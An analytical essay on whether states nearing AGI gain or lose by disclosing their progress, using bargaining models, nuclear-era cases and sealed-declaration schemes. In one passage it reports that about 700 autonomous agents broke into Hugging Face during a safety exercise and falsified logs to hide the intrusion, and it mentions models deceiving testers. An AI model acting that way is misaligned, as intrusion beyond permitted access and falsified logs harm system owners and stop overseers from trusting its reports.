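A leader that is near AGI cannot reassure other states by disclosing how close it is, but it can try to reassure them about its intentions. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession and carries it out on schedule, whether or not the other has promised anything in return. The next concession can be larger if the other side reciprocates, but the first side can stop if the other takes advantage. No single concession should leave a state unable to defend itself.

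A state can send withdrawn troops back, but a leader cannot take back information it has disclosed. Osgood's method is therefore better suited to information that would do the leader little harm even if the rival gave nothing in return, such as the number of chips in a data centre that satellites can already see. It is badly suited to an announcement that AGI is a year away, because that one disclosure may be all the rival needs.

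The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) that a reassuring gesture has to involve some sacrifice, because a state with bad intentions would otherwise make it too. Suppose a leader gains 15 points if its rival trusts it. A restrained leader loses 5 points by opening its laboratories to inspectors, while one that plans to use AGI against the rival loses 20, since inspectors might uncover the plan. Only the restrained leader gains overall by opening its laboratories, so the rival can infer from the invitation that the leader is restrained.

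The gesture may fail close to AGI for the same reason as the promises discussed earlier. If an aggressive leader needs only a few more months without an attack, the rival's trust might be worth 100 points to it, and it too would accept the inspectors. A leader that wants to reassure its rival in this way should start years before AGI, while good behaviour still requires a sacrifice and it would gain little by deceiving the rival.

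In September 2026 the Chinese analyst Liu Chong called on American companies to take the lead in disclosing the risks of AI. The request suits China, which would learn from the disclosures without making any of its own, but it is also reasonable. The companies with the most capable models will probably encounter new dangers first, and their warnings could help others avoid the same accidents.

But a company can report a risk, such as its model deceiving a tester, without revealing how long it expects to take to reach AGI. The two governments have also begun with risk. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's account of a November speech, Bessent said they were setting up a channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice in testing models before release. Neither step would require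 Washington to state how far ahead it is.

The separation is not perfect, because an incident can reveal what a system can do. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. Even if American companies published such a case only as a warning, Chinese analysts would learn from it that American agents can work together on that scale, and could raise their estimate of American progress.

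They might also doubt the warning's motive. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes how Chinese media reacted in September when Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a more moderate pace of development. China Daily dismissed the calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times accused Anthropic of following a Cold War playbook. But Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ over how to frame and rank them.

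Kydd's argument may explain the hostile reaction. A leader that warns of danger and then asks everybody to slow down would keep its lead if they agreed, so a leader interested only in dominance would give the same warning. American companies would be more convincing if they disclosed something that clearly hurt them, such as a defect in a model they were trying to sell.

### The case for the laggard

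In the three-position example, a far state discloses when it fears attack more than coercion. If an attack is uncertain, it should disclose once the chance of attack exceeds 10 / 50, or 20 per cent. If it would lose 30 points from coercion instead of 10, it should stay silent until that chance reaches 60 per cent.

As explained earlier, a state with a monopoly on AGI may attack a laggard that is about to catch up. If the leader wrongly suspects that a laggard is that close, the laggard has good reason to open its laboratories to inspection, even if revealing its weakness hurts its position in the next negotiation.

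China does not fit this description well today. The United States has no monopoly on AGI to defend, and few people in Washington seem to think that China is about to get there first. Admitting a lag in released models would neither hurt nor help Beijing much, because Washington already has its own estimates.

A laggard's disclosure might also put pressure on the leader. A leader can excuse its silence by claiming that no safe method of proof exists. If the laggard lets inspectors in without losing its secrets, it shows that one does. In the earlier example, the rival may then raise its estimate of the share of midway and far states that could prove their positions from 30 to 80 per cent, and at q* = 0.4 a silent leader would be in danger. The pressure would make the leader safer only if the leader had something reassuring to show.

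But the leader might take the information and offer none. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several informed parties trying to influence one decision-maker. Under some conditions, when the others reveal more, each party reveals less if disclosing evidence carries a penalty, and more if hiding it does. The parallel with two states is loose, because each state is both an informed party and the audience for the other. But the main penalty for disclosing progress towards AGI is the loss of secrets, so the first case seems closer, and a laggard should not count on the leader to follow its example.

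### The case for neither

If the rival attacks nobody while everyone is silent, neither a state near AGI nor one far from it has a reason to disclose. This happens in the example at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6. For two states with nuclear weapons, the threshold for an open strike may be higher than both, so leader and laggard could remain silent for years without provoking a war. Similarly, in Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt about a small power's weapons could benefit both sides.

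Concealment can also make an attack less likely to succeed. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Karl Mueller on how to avert attacks on AGI projects. The editors list concealing facilities among the defensive measures he discusses and transparency among the inducements. A leader could do both by hiding the location of its most important machines while showing the rival evidence of how good its models are, so the need to hide the machines is not in itself a reason to hide progress.

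In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states cannot be sure what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. States may assume the worst and strike early for fear of falling behind. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, which would leave many years for mistakes.

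Kreps concludes that states would be safer if they reached AGI quickly and were transparent with one another. This transparency would consist of published test results, the scale of training runs and the energy that data centres use, which would allow a rival to follow progress without seeing anyone's code or training data. She also hopes that AGI could help prevent wars by simulating how each side would react in a crisis.

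A small calculation supports her worry about time. The three-position example fixes the rival's estimate at 0.30, but over twenty years rumours, leaks and product launches will push it up and down, and it has to cross the threshold only once to trigger an attack. A 2 per cent yearly chance of a mistaken attack adds up to about 10 per cent over five years and 33 per cent over twenty. If haste raises the yearly chance to nearly 8 per cent, the total over five years is also 33 per cent, and arriving sooner no longer reduces the risk.

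Haste might well have that effect. Miles Brundage argues in another chapter that competition already leads companies to cut corners. By 2025 their published safety reports described external testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a finished model back for many months. He attributes some of the change to better procedures and some to competition. He also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide, and there is little reason to hurry through it.

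The case for transparency still holds, since states can publish test results without racing. But Kreps recognises that the incentives are unequal. If only one state opens up, it may end up worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. She suggests that democracies may value open testing as a way to signal restraint or build alliances, while China might conclude that secrecy gives it an advantage. On that view, the United States is more likely to disclose first because of its political system, not because it is ahead.

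### Who gains by going first

Which state has reason to disclose first depends on whether the laggard overestimates or underestimates the leader's progress, how wide the gap is, and how much an attacker would lose by attacking. When an attacker would lose little, a state wants above all to avoid looking dangerous. When an attacker would lose so much that nobody will attack, looking strong gets a state better terms, as the bargaining examples showed.

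If the reports Mazarr has seen are representative, Chinese experts tend to underrate the American lead. Washington therefore has little to gain by announcing that AGI is near, unless it can first protect its laboratories from sabotage, which would have far fewer downsides for China than bombing them. If Washington believes that China is further behind than it is, Beijing could gain bargaining power by proving that it is close.

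The table shows which state would benefit from disclosing first if the other believed the disclosure. Disclosing can benefit a state and still make the race more dangerous. This is most likely when the gap is narrow, because both states may cut their precautions once they know how close they are.

| Laggard's view of the leader's progress | Gap | Attack | Who gains by disclosing first |
|---|---|---|---|
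| Exaggerated | Wide | Cheap | The leader, because the laggard has less reason to attack |
| Exaggerated | Wide | Costly | Neither; there is no attack to prevent, and either would weaken its bargaining position |
| Exaggerated | Narrow | Cheap | The leader, if it fears an attack more than a closer race |
| Exaggerated | Narrow | Costly | The laggard, if the leader thinks it is further behind than it is |
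| Underrated | Wide | Cheap | The laggard, if the leader wrongly suspects it of catching up; otherwise neither |
| Underrated | Wide | Costly | The leader, because the laggard may settle for less |
| Underrated | Narrow | Cheap | Neither; each would give the other a reason to attack |
| Underrated | Narrow | Costly | The laggard, if the leader thinks it is further behind than it is |

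## What happened when one side disclosed or concealed alone?

No state has yet told a rival how close it is to AGI, so the nearest evidence comes from rivalries over weapons. In the five cases below, one side revealed or hid its strength without an agreement that the other would do the same.

### The atomic bomb, 1944 to 1949

In 1944 the United States was building an atomic bomb with British help. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had a much smaller programme and good spies. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the Americans, argued in a memorandum dated July 3, 1944, that Roosevelt and Churchill should tell Moscow about the bomb before it was ready. In a later account reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Bohr said that early consultation among the wartime allies might do much to build the trust they would need after the war.

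According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr knew how little the Soviet government valued telling the truth, but he thought it essential to approach Moscow very early. His timing makes sense if a gesture has to involve some sacrifice to be reassuring. An offer to share control of a weapon that did not yet exist would have revealed more about American intentions than an offer made after the United States had secured its lead.

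In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of telling the world about the atomic bomb project as a step towards an agreement on its control. Their text, which the Atomic Archive publishes as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, also calls for enquiries into Niels Bohr's activities.

No American president had mentioned the atomic bomb to Stalin until July 24, 1945, when Truman did so at the Potsdam conference. Nobody has found an official record of the conversation, according to an *Editor's Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. In Truman's account, he casually mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Truman was wrong when he later wrote on the back of a photograph that Stalin had not known what Truman was talking about. Soviet spies had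 told Stalin about the project three years before Truman learned of it, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*.

Stalin therefore learned little about the bomb from Truman's remark, but he could see that Truman was not offering to discuss how to control it. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who was at Potsdam, recalled in his memoirs that Stalin decided that evening to tell his scientists to hurry. The destruction of Hiroshima two weeks later would probably have prompted the same order even if Truman had said nothing.

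The next American disclosure was far more detailed. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, had advised Roosevelt to make almost every aspect of the project public once the war ended or the bomb was used, as he recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference*. On August 12, 1945, three days after Nagasaki was bombed, the government published the Smyth Report, an account by the physicist Henry Smyth that described the methods of making uranium-235 and plutonium but left out the design of the bomb. A Russian translation appeared within months. Soviet scientists could learn from it which methods had worked, though it's hard to say how much time this saved them, because their spies had supplied much more. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design, which Smyth had not described.

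Moscow took the opposite approach to its own progress. In 1946 it turned down the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control in stages. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, declared that the secret of the atomic bomb had long ceased to exist. This suggested that the Soviet Union had the bomb or soon would, but its first test was still almost two years away. American analysts were not persuaded, and in July 1949 they thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

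The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and did not announce it. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris a few days later, and Truman announced the explosion on September 23. The Soviet news agency TASS responded that the country had been doing extensive blasting for construction and had possessed the atomic weapon since 1947.

So the Soviet government hinted that it had a bomb before it had one, then kept quiet just after building its first. A laggard might do this if it feared looking weak at first and then, once it had nearly caught up, feared being attacked before it had enough weapons to retaliate. But the Soviet state kept most military matters secret anyway, and Stalin may simply have wanted to avoid prompting the Americans to speed up their own weapons work. If so, he failed, since Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

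During its four-year nuclear monopoly, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans proposed it. Soviet secrecy was only one reason. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe.

### The missile gap, 1961

In the late 1950s the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his long-range missiles, and many Americans believed their country had fallen behind. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. His deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 the new administration had concluded that the gap existed but was in America's favour. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters this.

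By September, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but Khrushchev did not know how much the Americans knew.

On October 21 Gilpatric told him, in a speech to business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman* quotes Gilpatric as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Kremlin boasts at face value. He added that American nuclear forces were so strong that any attack that brought them into play would be self-destruction. Kennedy and the State Department approved the text, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*.

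Gilpatric explained the purpose of the disclosure in a 1986 interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. The administration wanted to convince Moscow that it would meet any threat to Berlin, where the two sides were in a dangerous dispute over access. It also wanted its European allies to spend more on conventional forces. Gilpatric went to Europe right after the disclosure and found that citing the figures made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. The leader can therefore gain from revealing its lead even if its rival does not respond.

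Moscow could not simply take Washington's word about American strength. A memorandum from early in the administration, published by the Office of the Historian, advised officials to claim superiority only if the facts supported it, but to avoid any suggestion that the United States was weaker, whatever the facts turned out to be. A government following that advice would not have admitted to being behind. Gilpatric's claim was correct, however, and Khrushchev could check it against his own numbers.

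Historians disagree about what the speech led to. In May 1962 the Soviet leadership decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The plan involved about 40 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The previous autumn, the Americans had estimated that the Soviets had fewer intercontinental launchers than that. On one view, Gilpatric exposed a bluff that had given Khrushchev much of his leverage, so Khrushchev looked for a quick and cheap way to make up the difference.

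The main rival explanation is that Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba to protect it. The United States had backed a failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he stressed the danger of another in his memoirs. He also resented the American missiles in Turkey and hoped for a stronger position over Berlin. Several of these motives may have applied at once. The decision came seven months after Gilpatric's speech, and Khrushchev would have known he was behind without it. At most, the speech contributed by making his weakness public, which took away his easiest option of continuing to hide it.

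Khrushchev withdrew his deadline for a Berlin settlement on October 17, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech did not cause him to back down.

The United States also kept building missiles even though it knew it was ahead. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first asked for several thousand Minuteman missiles and then for 2,000. He and McNamara recommended 1,000, which the Air Force found hard to accept.

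### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

In the early 1960s the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, but China was trying to build one in great secrecy. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously American officials considered stopping the Chinese program by force.

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear China "intolerable". In July Kennedy instructed his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and said that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons. In September American officials discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader.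 Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou would be shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs of Staff had completed a plan for a conventional air attack.

Accounts differ on how close this came to happening. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as talk rather than serious planning. The documents show real planning but no decision to attack.

American analysts knew much less about China's bomb program than they thought. Spy planes and satellites had photographed the main sites, but the analysts assumed China would use plutonium, as every other nuclear power had for its first bomb. They mistook part of the Baotou complex for a plutonium reactor and thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was far too small to make weapons-grade material, when in 1963 it was only months from producing enough for a bomb. In August 1964 they recognised a test site at Lop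 Nur that would be ready within two months, but because they believed China lacked the plutonium, they did not expect a test before the end of the year. China tested a uranium bomb on October 16.

Chinese secrecy therefore hid the right target as well as the date. A raid on Baotou, the site Kennedy had asked about, would have left intact the plant that was making the bomb's uranium.

The strongest argument against an attack came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In 1963 he concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, since the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. He expected Chinese leaders to stay cautious. In an April 1964 study he found that an attack might miss important sites, would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years and could provoke retaliation against Taiwan or American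 bases. In terms of the earlier decision rule, he thought the loss *L* was small, the chance of success *s* doubtful and the cost *c* high. Even certainty that China was about to test would not have justified a strike, so the probability *q* hardly mattered.

On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let China's nuclear test happen than to attack unprovoked and alone, and the president approved. Burr and Richelson cannot show that Robert Johnson's analysis decided the matter. The president was also running for election as the peace candidate, wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam, and had no Soviet partner for an attack. Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador again on September 25, without success.

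The United States then disclosed China's progress before China did. On September 29 the State Department told reporters that a Chinese test might come soon, and stressed that China was still far from being able to deliver a bomb. Officials hoped to reduce the shock in Asia and show that they were watching. China announced its test on the day it happened and promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Unlike Stalin in 1949, Mao had wanted the bomb partly for prestige, which a secret bomb could not bring.

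The state in danger of attack was the one catching up, as Burdette and Demelash would expect. But by 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had the bomb, so the United States had no monopoly to defend, and this probably made one more nuclear state easier to tolerate.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the clearest case of a weak state that could not convince a strong one of its weakness, though it was never a rival to the United States as China was. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in a way that inspectors could verify. Sanctions would remain until it did.

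Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how Iraq's leaders struggled to decide how much to reveal. Further admissions made it less likely that sanctions would be lifted, but continued denial also kept them in place. In a 2023 lecture, Braut-Hegghammer traced this problem to the first months, when Iraqi scientists recommended telling the inspectors everything, but Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, decided to declare only what foreigners seemed to know already. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment for a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq denied having.

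In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones instead of handing them over. Several officials later said independently that they had feared an attack if they admitted to still more weapons. Iraq was now mostly disarmed but had lost the best evidence of it, because nobody could count what had been burned, blown up or poured into the ground.

By 1992 the inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq no longer threatened its region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. But they could never reconcile Iraq's accounts. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents but claimed, implausibly, that it had not put them into weapons. Kamel defected the next month, and Iraq, afraid of what he would say, handed over the documents it had hidden. Sceptics on the Security Council took the handover as proof that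 Iraq was always hiding something.

A reputation for cheating is hard to escape because a search that finds nothing may only mean the weapons were well hidden. Suppose a government thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Iraq has weapons, and inspectors find none. If Iraq is an experienced cheat that could hide its weapons from them 80 per cent of the time, the government's estimate would fall only to 88 per cent. If Iraq could hide them only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall to 64 per cent.

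Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, pointed to two reasons why Saddam didn't do more to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of Duelfer's report, concludes that Saddam wanted sanctions to end while he preserved the ability to rebuild his weapons later. Duelfer also found that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, according to RFE/RL. Many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether their country had such weapons.

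Braut-Hegghammer's sources point more to fear and disorder. In early 2002 Iraqi officials considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. They worried that this would expose former suppliers, break non-proliferation treaties and reveal details of their missiles. Military secrecy was not their main concern. When Saddam's ministers ordered full cooperation, some subordinates refused, and some hid centrifuge designs in their gardens. Braut-Hegghammer also notes that the Iranian explanation dates from 1992 and that some of those who made that judgement took part in the postwar investigation.

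The accounts agree that Iraq's concealment made its later denials hard to believe, but they disagree about whether honesty would have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides scholars into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists. A post on Duck of Minerva partly shares this view, describing the war as an attempt to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If this school is right, convincing proof of weakness might have saved Saddam. The other school holds that the United States wanted to preserve and extend its dominance, in which case proof might have changed little.

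*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter, emphasises rewards, rating how credible it was at each stage that Iraq would benefit from giving way. Iraq made concessions in 1991 and 1995, when the prospect of a reward was fairly good, and held out in 1994 and from 1996 to 1998, when it was poor. The exception is 2002, when Iraq readmitted inspectors despite having little reason to expect a reward, but by then it had no programme left to give up. A weaker side is unlikely to offer proof of its weakness, and the proof is unlikely to help, if the stronger side will not say what it would accept as enough.

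### The American warhead total, 2010

On May 3, 2010, as governments met in New York to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States announced that its stockpile had contained 5,113 nuclear warheads the previous September. It also published yearly totals back to 1962. Outside experts had already estimated the number quite closely, so the disclosure revealed little that a rival could use. The US government hoped to show that it was serious about disarmament and to encourage other countries to be as open.

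Britain announced later that month that it would have no more than 225 warheads. China, which outside experts thought had about 240, gave no number. It had still not published one by the mid-2020s, when the Pentagon estimated that it had more than 600. The closest it had come was a 2004 Foreign Ministry statement that China's arsenal was the smallest among the five recognised nuclear powers.

Chinese officials and scholars argue that this kind of transparency burdens the weaker side. A state with thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines, can publish the total and remain just as hard to disarm, but a state with a few dozen long-range missiles depends on its enemy not knowing whether it has found them all. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin has argued that uncertainty about numbers helps protect China's small force. An attacker that has located 30 missiles may believe it can destroy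 them all if it knows the total is 30, but it cannot count on escaping retaliation if the total could be as high as 45.

China therefore prefers to be open about its intentions, above all its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and wants the states with the largest arsenals to disclose and cut theirs before it does. One objection is that China could break that promise without warning but would need time to build more missiles. China may also have hidden the size of its arsenal simply because it keeps most of its military affairs secret, or because it planned to build more weapons and didn't want others to know how many it started with. The arsenal's later growth is consistent with such a plan, but China may instead have built more missiles because it came to doubt that secrecy alone would protect the few it had.

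### How the two fears compare with the record

| Case | Did revealing a lead bring an attack? | Did revealing weakness hurt the laggard? |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944 to 1949 | No, but Moscow sped up its programme | Not tested; Moscow hid how far behind it was |
| Missile gap, 1961 | No, though it may have contributed to the Cuban deployment | Yes; Khrushchev lost the use of his bluff |
| China's bomb, 1963 and 1964 | Not tested; the leader considered attacking the laggard | Probably not; China's weakness was an argument for leaving it alone |
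| Iraq, 1991 to 2003 | Not tested; the leader attacked | Not tested; Iraq failed to prove its weakness and was invaded |
| Warhead total, 2010 | No | Not tested; China gave no total |

The leader revealed its strength in three of the cases, and no laggard attacked it. These cases offer only limited reassurance to a state approaching AGI, because at Potsdam, in 1961 and in 2010 the United States already had the weapons it disclosed. An attack would have been dangerous and too late to stop it from getting them. A leader twelve months from AGI would be announcing an advantage it did not yet have. Bohr's proposal of 1944 is the only one of these disclosures that would have come before the weapon existed, and Roosevelt and Churchill rejected it. Even that disclosure would have gone to the Soviet Union, an ally that was fighting Germany for its survival and was in no position to attack.

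The record better supports the idea that a laggard is in danger when others think it is catching up. The United States planned for a strike on China and attacked Iraq on a far larger scale. Robert Johnson persuaded colleagues that China would stay weak even with a bomb, but nobody succeeded in making the same case for Iraq, which was in fact weak.

The fear of losing bargaining power fits Khrushchev best. But he had exaggerated his strength, so he lost bargaining power that an honest laggard would never have had. A Chinese government that had made no claims about AGI would have less to lose from exposure than one that had boasted of being level with the leader.

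Five cases are too few to settle much, and these are well known largely because something went wrong or nearly did. Disclosures that calmed a rival without incident are easy to forget. The United States was also the leader in all five, so it is impossible to tell how much its conduct reflected its lead rather than its politics. It also had, or would soon have, far more nuclear weapons than the other side each time. It still has more than China, but either country could now do the other terrible harm with them, whatever happened in AI.

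The greatest difference between nuclear and AI disclosures is that inspectors can count warheads. Another government can compare a declared total of 5,113 warheads with factories, bases and submarines, whereas a test score describes only one model on one day. Iraq's experience suggests that it would also be harder for a state to prove it had given up a dangerous model. Inspectors could dig for fragments of the weapons Iraq had destroyed, but a laboratory that deleted a model would leave no physical remains and could not show that nobody had kept a copy.

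## Does exchanging information at the same time remove the asymmetry?

If two states disclose at the same moment, neither need worry that the other will listen and say nothing, or will adjust its answer to suit what it has heard. But each can still act on what it learns. If the leader is twelve months from AGI and the laggard eighteen, the laggard learns that it has a year to act, and the leader learns that it can offer less in negotiations.

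Suppose that the leader loses 10 points by revealing how close it is to AGI, because an attack becomes more likely, and the laggard loses 30 points in bargaining power by doing the same. Each gains 15 points by learning how close the other is. If the leader goes first and there is an even chance that the laggard will not reply, the leader can expect to lose 2.5 points. If both are certain to disclose at the same time, the leader gains 5 points. But the laggard would lose 15 points overall even if the exchange were perfectly timed, so it refuses.

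The leader would lose by compensating the laggard for taking part, because it would have to give up 15 points to gain 5. If it valued the laggard's information at 30 points instead of 15, it would gain 20 from the exchange and could offer the laggard something worth between 15 and 20, such as access to chips. Reciprocal disclosure, in which each side reveals the same kind of information on the same terms, may therefore be acceptable to both only if one side compensates the other.

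A fair exchange can also make the race more dangerous. In the earlier example of two bitter rivals separated by a narrow gap, the risk of disaster was 10 per cent when neither disclosed and 90 per cent when both did.

### Sealed declarations

Two governments cannot easily send each other messages at exactly the same time, so whichever sends second could read the other's message first. Cryptographers solve this with a commitment scheme, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody can change. It uses a hash function, a procedure anyone can use to turn a text into a short string called a digest. Nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same digest.

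1. Each state writes its declaration, starting with its own name, and adds a long random number that it keeps secret.
2. It runs the declaration and the number through the hash function and publishes the digest.
3. Once both digests are public, each state publishes its declaration and its random number.
4. Each state runs the other's declaration and number through the same function and checks that the result matches the digest.

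Without the random number, the laggard could guess the leader's answer by computing the digests of "twelve months", "thirteen months" and every other plausible answer, and seeing which one matched. Including the name prevents the laggard from publishing the leader's digest as its own, waiting for the leader to reveal its text, and then revealing the same text.

Once both digests are public, neither state can change its answer, so neither can tailor it to what the other discloses. Otherwise, a laggard that heard the leader say "twelve months" might claim thirteen to look nearly level, and a leader that heard the laggard say "eighteen months" might claim sixteen to calm its rival.

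However, a digest proves only that a declaration has not changed since it was sealed. A leader twelve months from AGI can seal a declaration of "thirty months" and still pass the check in step 4. The leader could also seal a digest of a model's weights, so that inspectors could later confirm they were testing the same model. That would stop the leader from substituting a weaker model after hearing the laggard's answer, but not from sealing a weaker one to begin with.

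A state can also refuse to open its declaration. One message will always arrive before the other, so the laggard may read the leader's declaration and keep its own sealed. In the example above, the laggard has then gained its 15 points and would lose 30 by opening its declaration, so it will open it only if it would lose more than 30 by refusing. Refusing would do it some harm, because it would publicly break an agreement and the leader would suspect that the sealed answer is embarrassing. The two states could give both declarations to a third party to publish together, if they could find one that both trusted. They could also open their declarations bit by bit, which would make the exchange a staged one.

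### Why proof can be dangerous

A rival will want evidence that a sealed declaration is true, and the best evidence usually comes from letting the rival inspect. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this transparency-security trade-off is the main obstacle to limiting weapons.

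In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and a second, the monitor, wants to prevent it. In each round, the monitor either takes costly action, such as going to war or building up its own forces, or offers a settlement. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm in secret. A deal deters it from cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one round, *k* is the cost of the attempt, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off a cheating state would be if it armed than if it were punished, *S* is the total that a deal saves the two states, and δ is slightly less than 1 because the states value future rounds a little less than the current one. The left side is the most the monitor can offer for honesty, multiplied by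 the chance that a cheating state would lose it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements conflict. Suppose the dispute is worth 100 points. War is worth 60 to the monitor and 30 to the other state, and destroys the remaining 10. If the other state managed to arm, war would be worth 80 to it. Each attempt uses up 1 point, and δ is 0.99.

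| Chance that a secret attempt succeeds in one round | Chance of detection needed | Most that war can be worth to the monitor before it breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 33 per cent | 66 |
| 20 per cent | 87 per cent | 61 |

The middle column assumes that monitoring gives no military advantage. The last column follows from the other state's option of expelling the inspectors and arming openly, which is worth about 34 points to that state in the first row and 39 in the second. A deal has to leave it at least that much, so the monitor can get at most 66 points in the first row and 61 in the second. If the inspectors' discoveries made war worth more than that to the monitor, it would attack. In the second row, the monitor already expects 60 points from war, so inspectors have to catch most cheating while adding no more than 1 point to that figure.

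Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing useful for war, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They show in an online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that their main results hold when both states can arm and inspect each other. Inspecting each other on the same day would therefore not remove the trade-off between detecting cheating and revealing information useful for war.

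The historical evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so only inspectors could have checked limits on air forces. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee to defend it, so disclosure could have weakened Britain's standing with an ally as well as an enemy.

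Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors in Iraq because he feared a coup. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Captured recordings of his meetings show officials discussing this danger.

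Coe and Vaynman's most useful case for AI is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In the first talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology and industrial processes. It later proposed inspecting a single production site with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but not how any permitted missile worked. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

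The three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they were important, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Still, the INF case suggests that a state disclosing its distance from AGI would need a test that gives its rival a narrow answer and nothing else. In the INF case, the sensor checked for a known type of missile. Nobody has an equally clear sign that a model is twelve months from AGI, and inspectors who tried to work it out from training methods and unreleased models would learn much that could help their own laboratories.

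### Can inspectors recognise an AGI project?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines technologies with both civilian and military uses. As Katzke and Futerman summarise its argument, inspectors have to look more closely when military use is harder to tell from civilian use, and they are likely to see more secrets when the technology is more deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces.

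AI does badly on both counts. Kreps and colleagues write in their introduction to a 2025 volume they edited that Vaynman and Volpe's chapter on AGI places it in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. But military and civilian AI often work in the same way, so checking compliance with a limit would intrude on both military and economic secrets.

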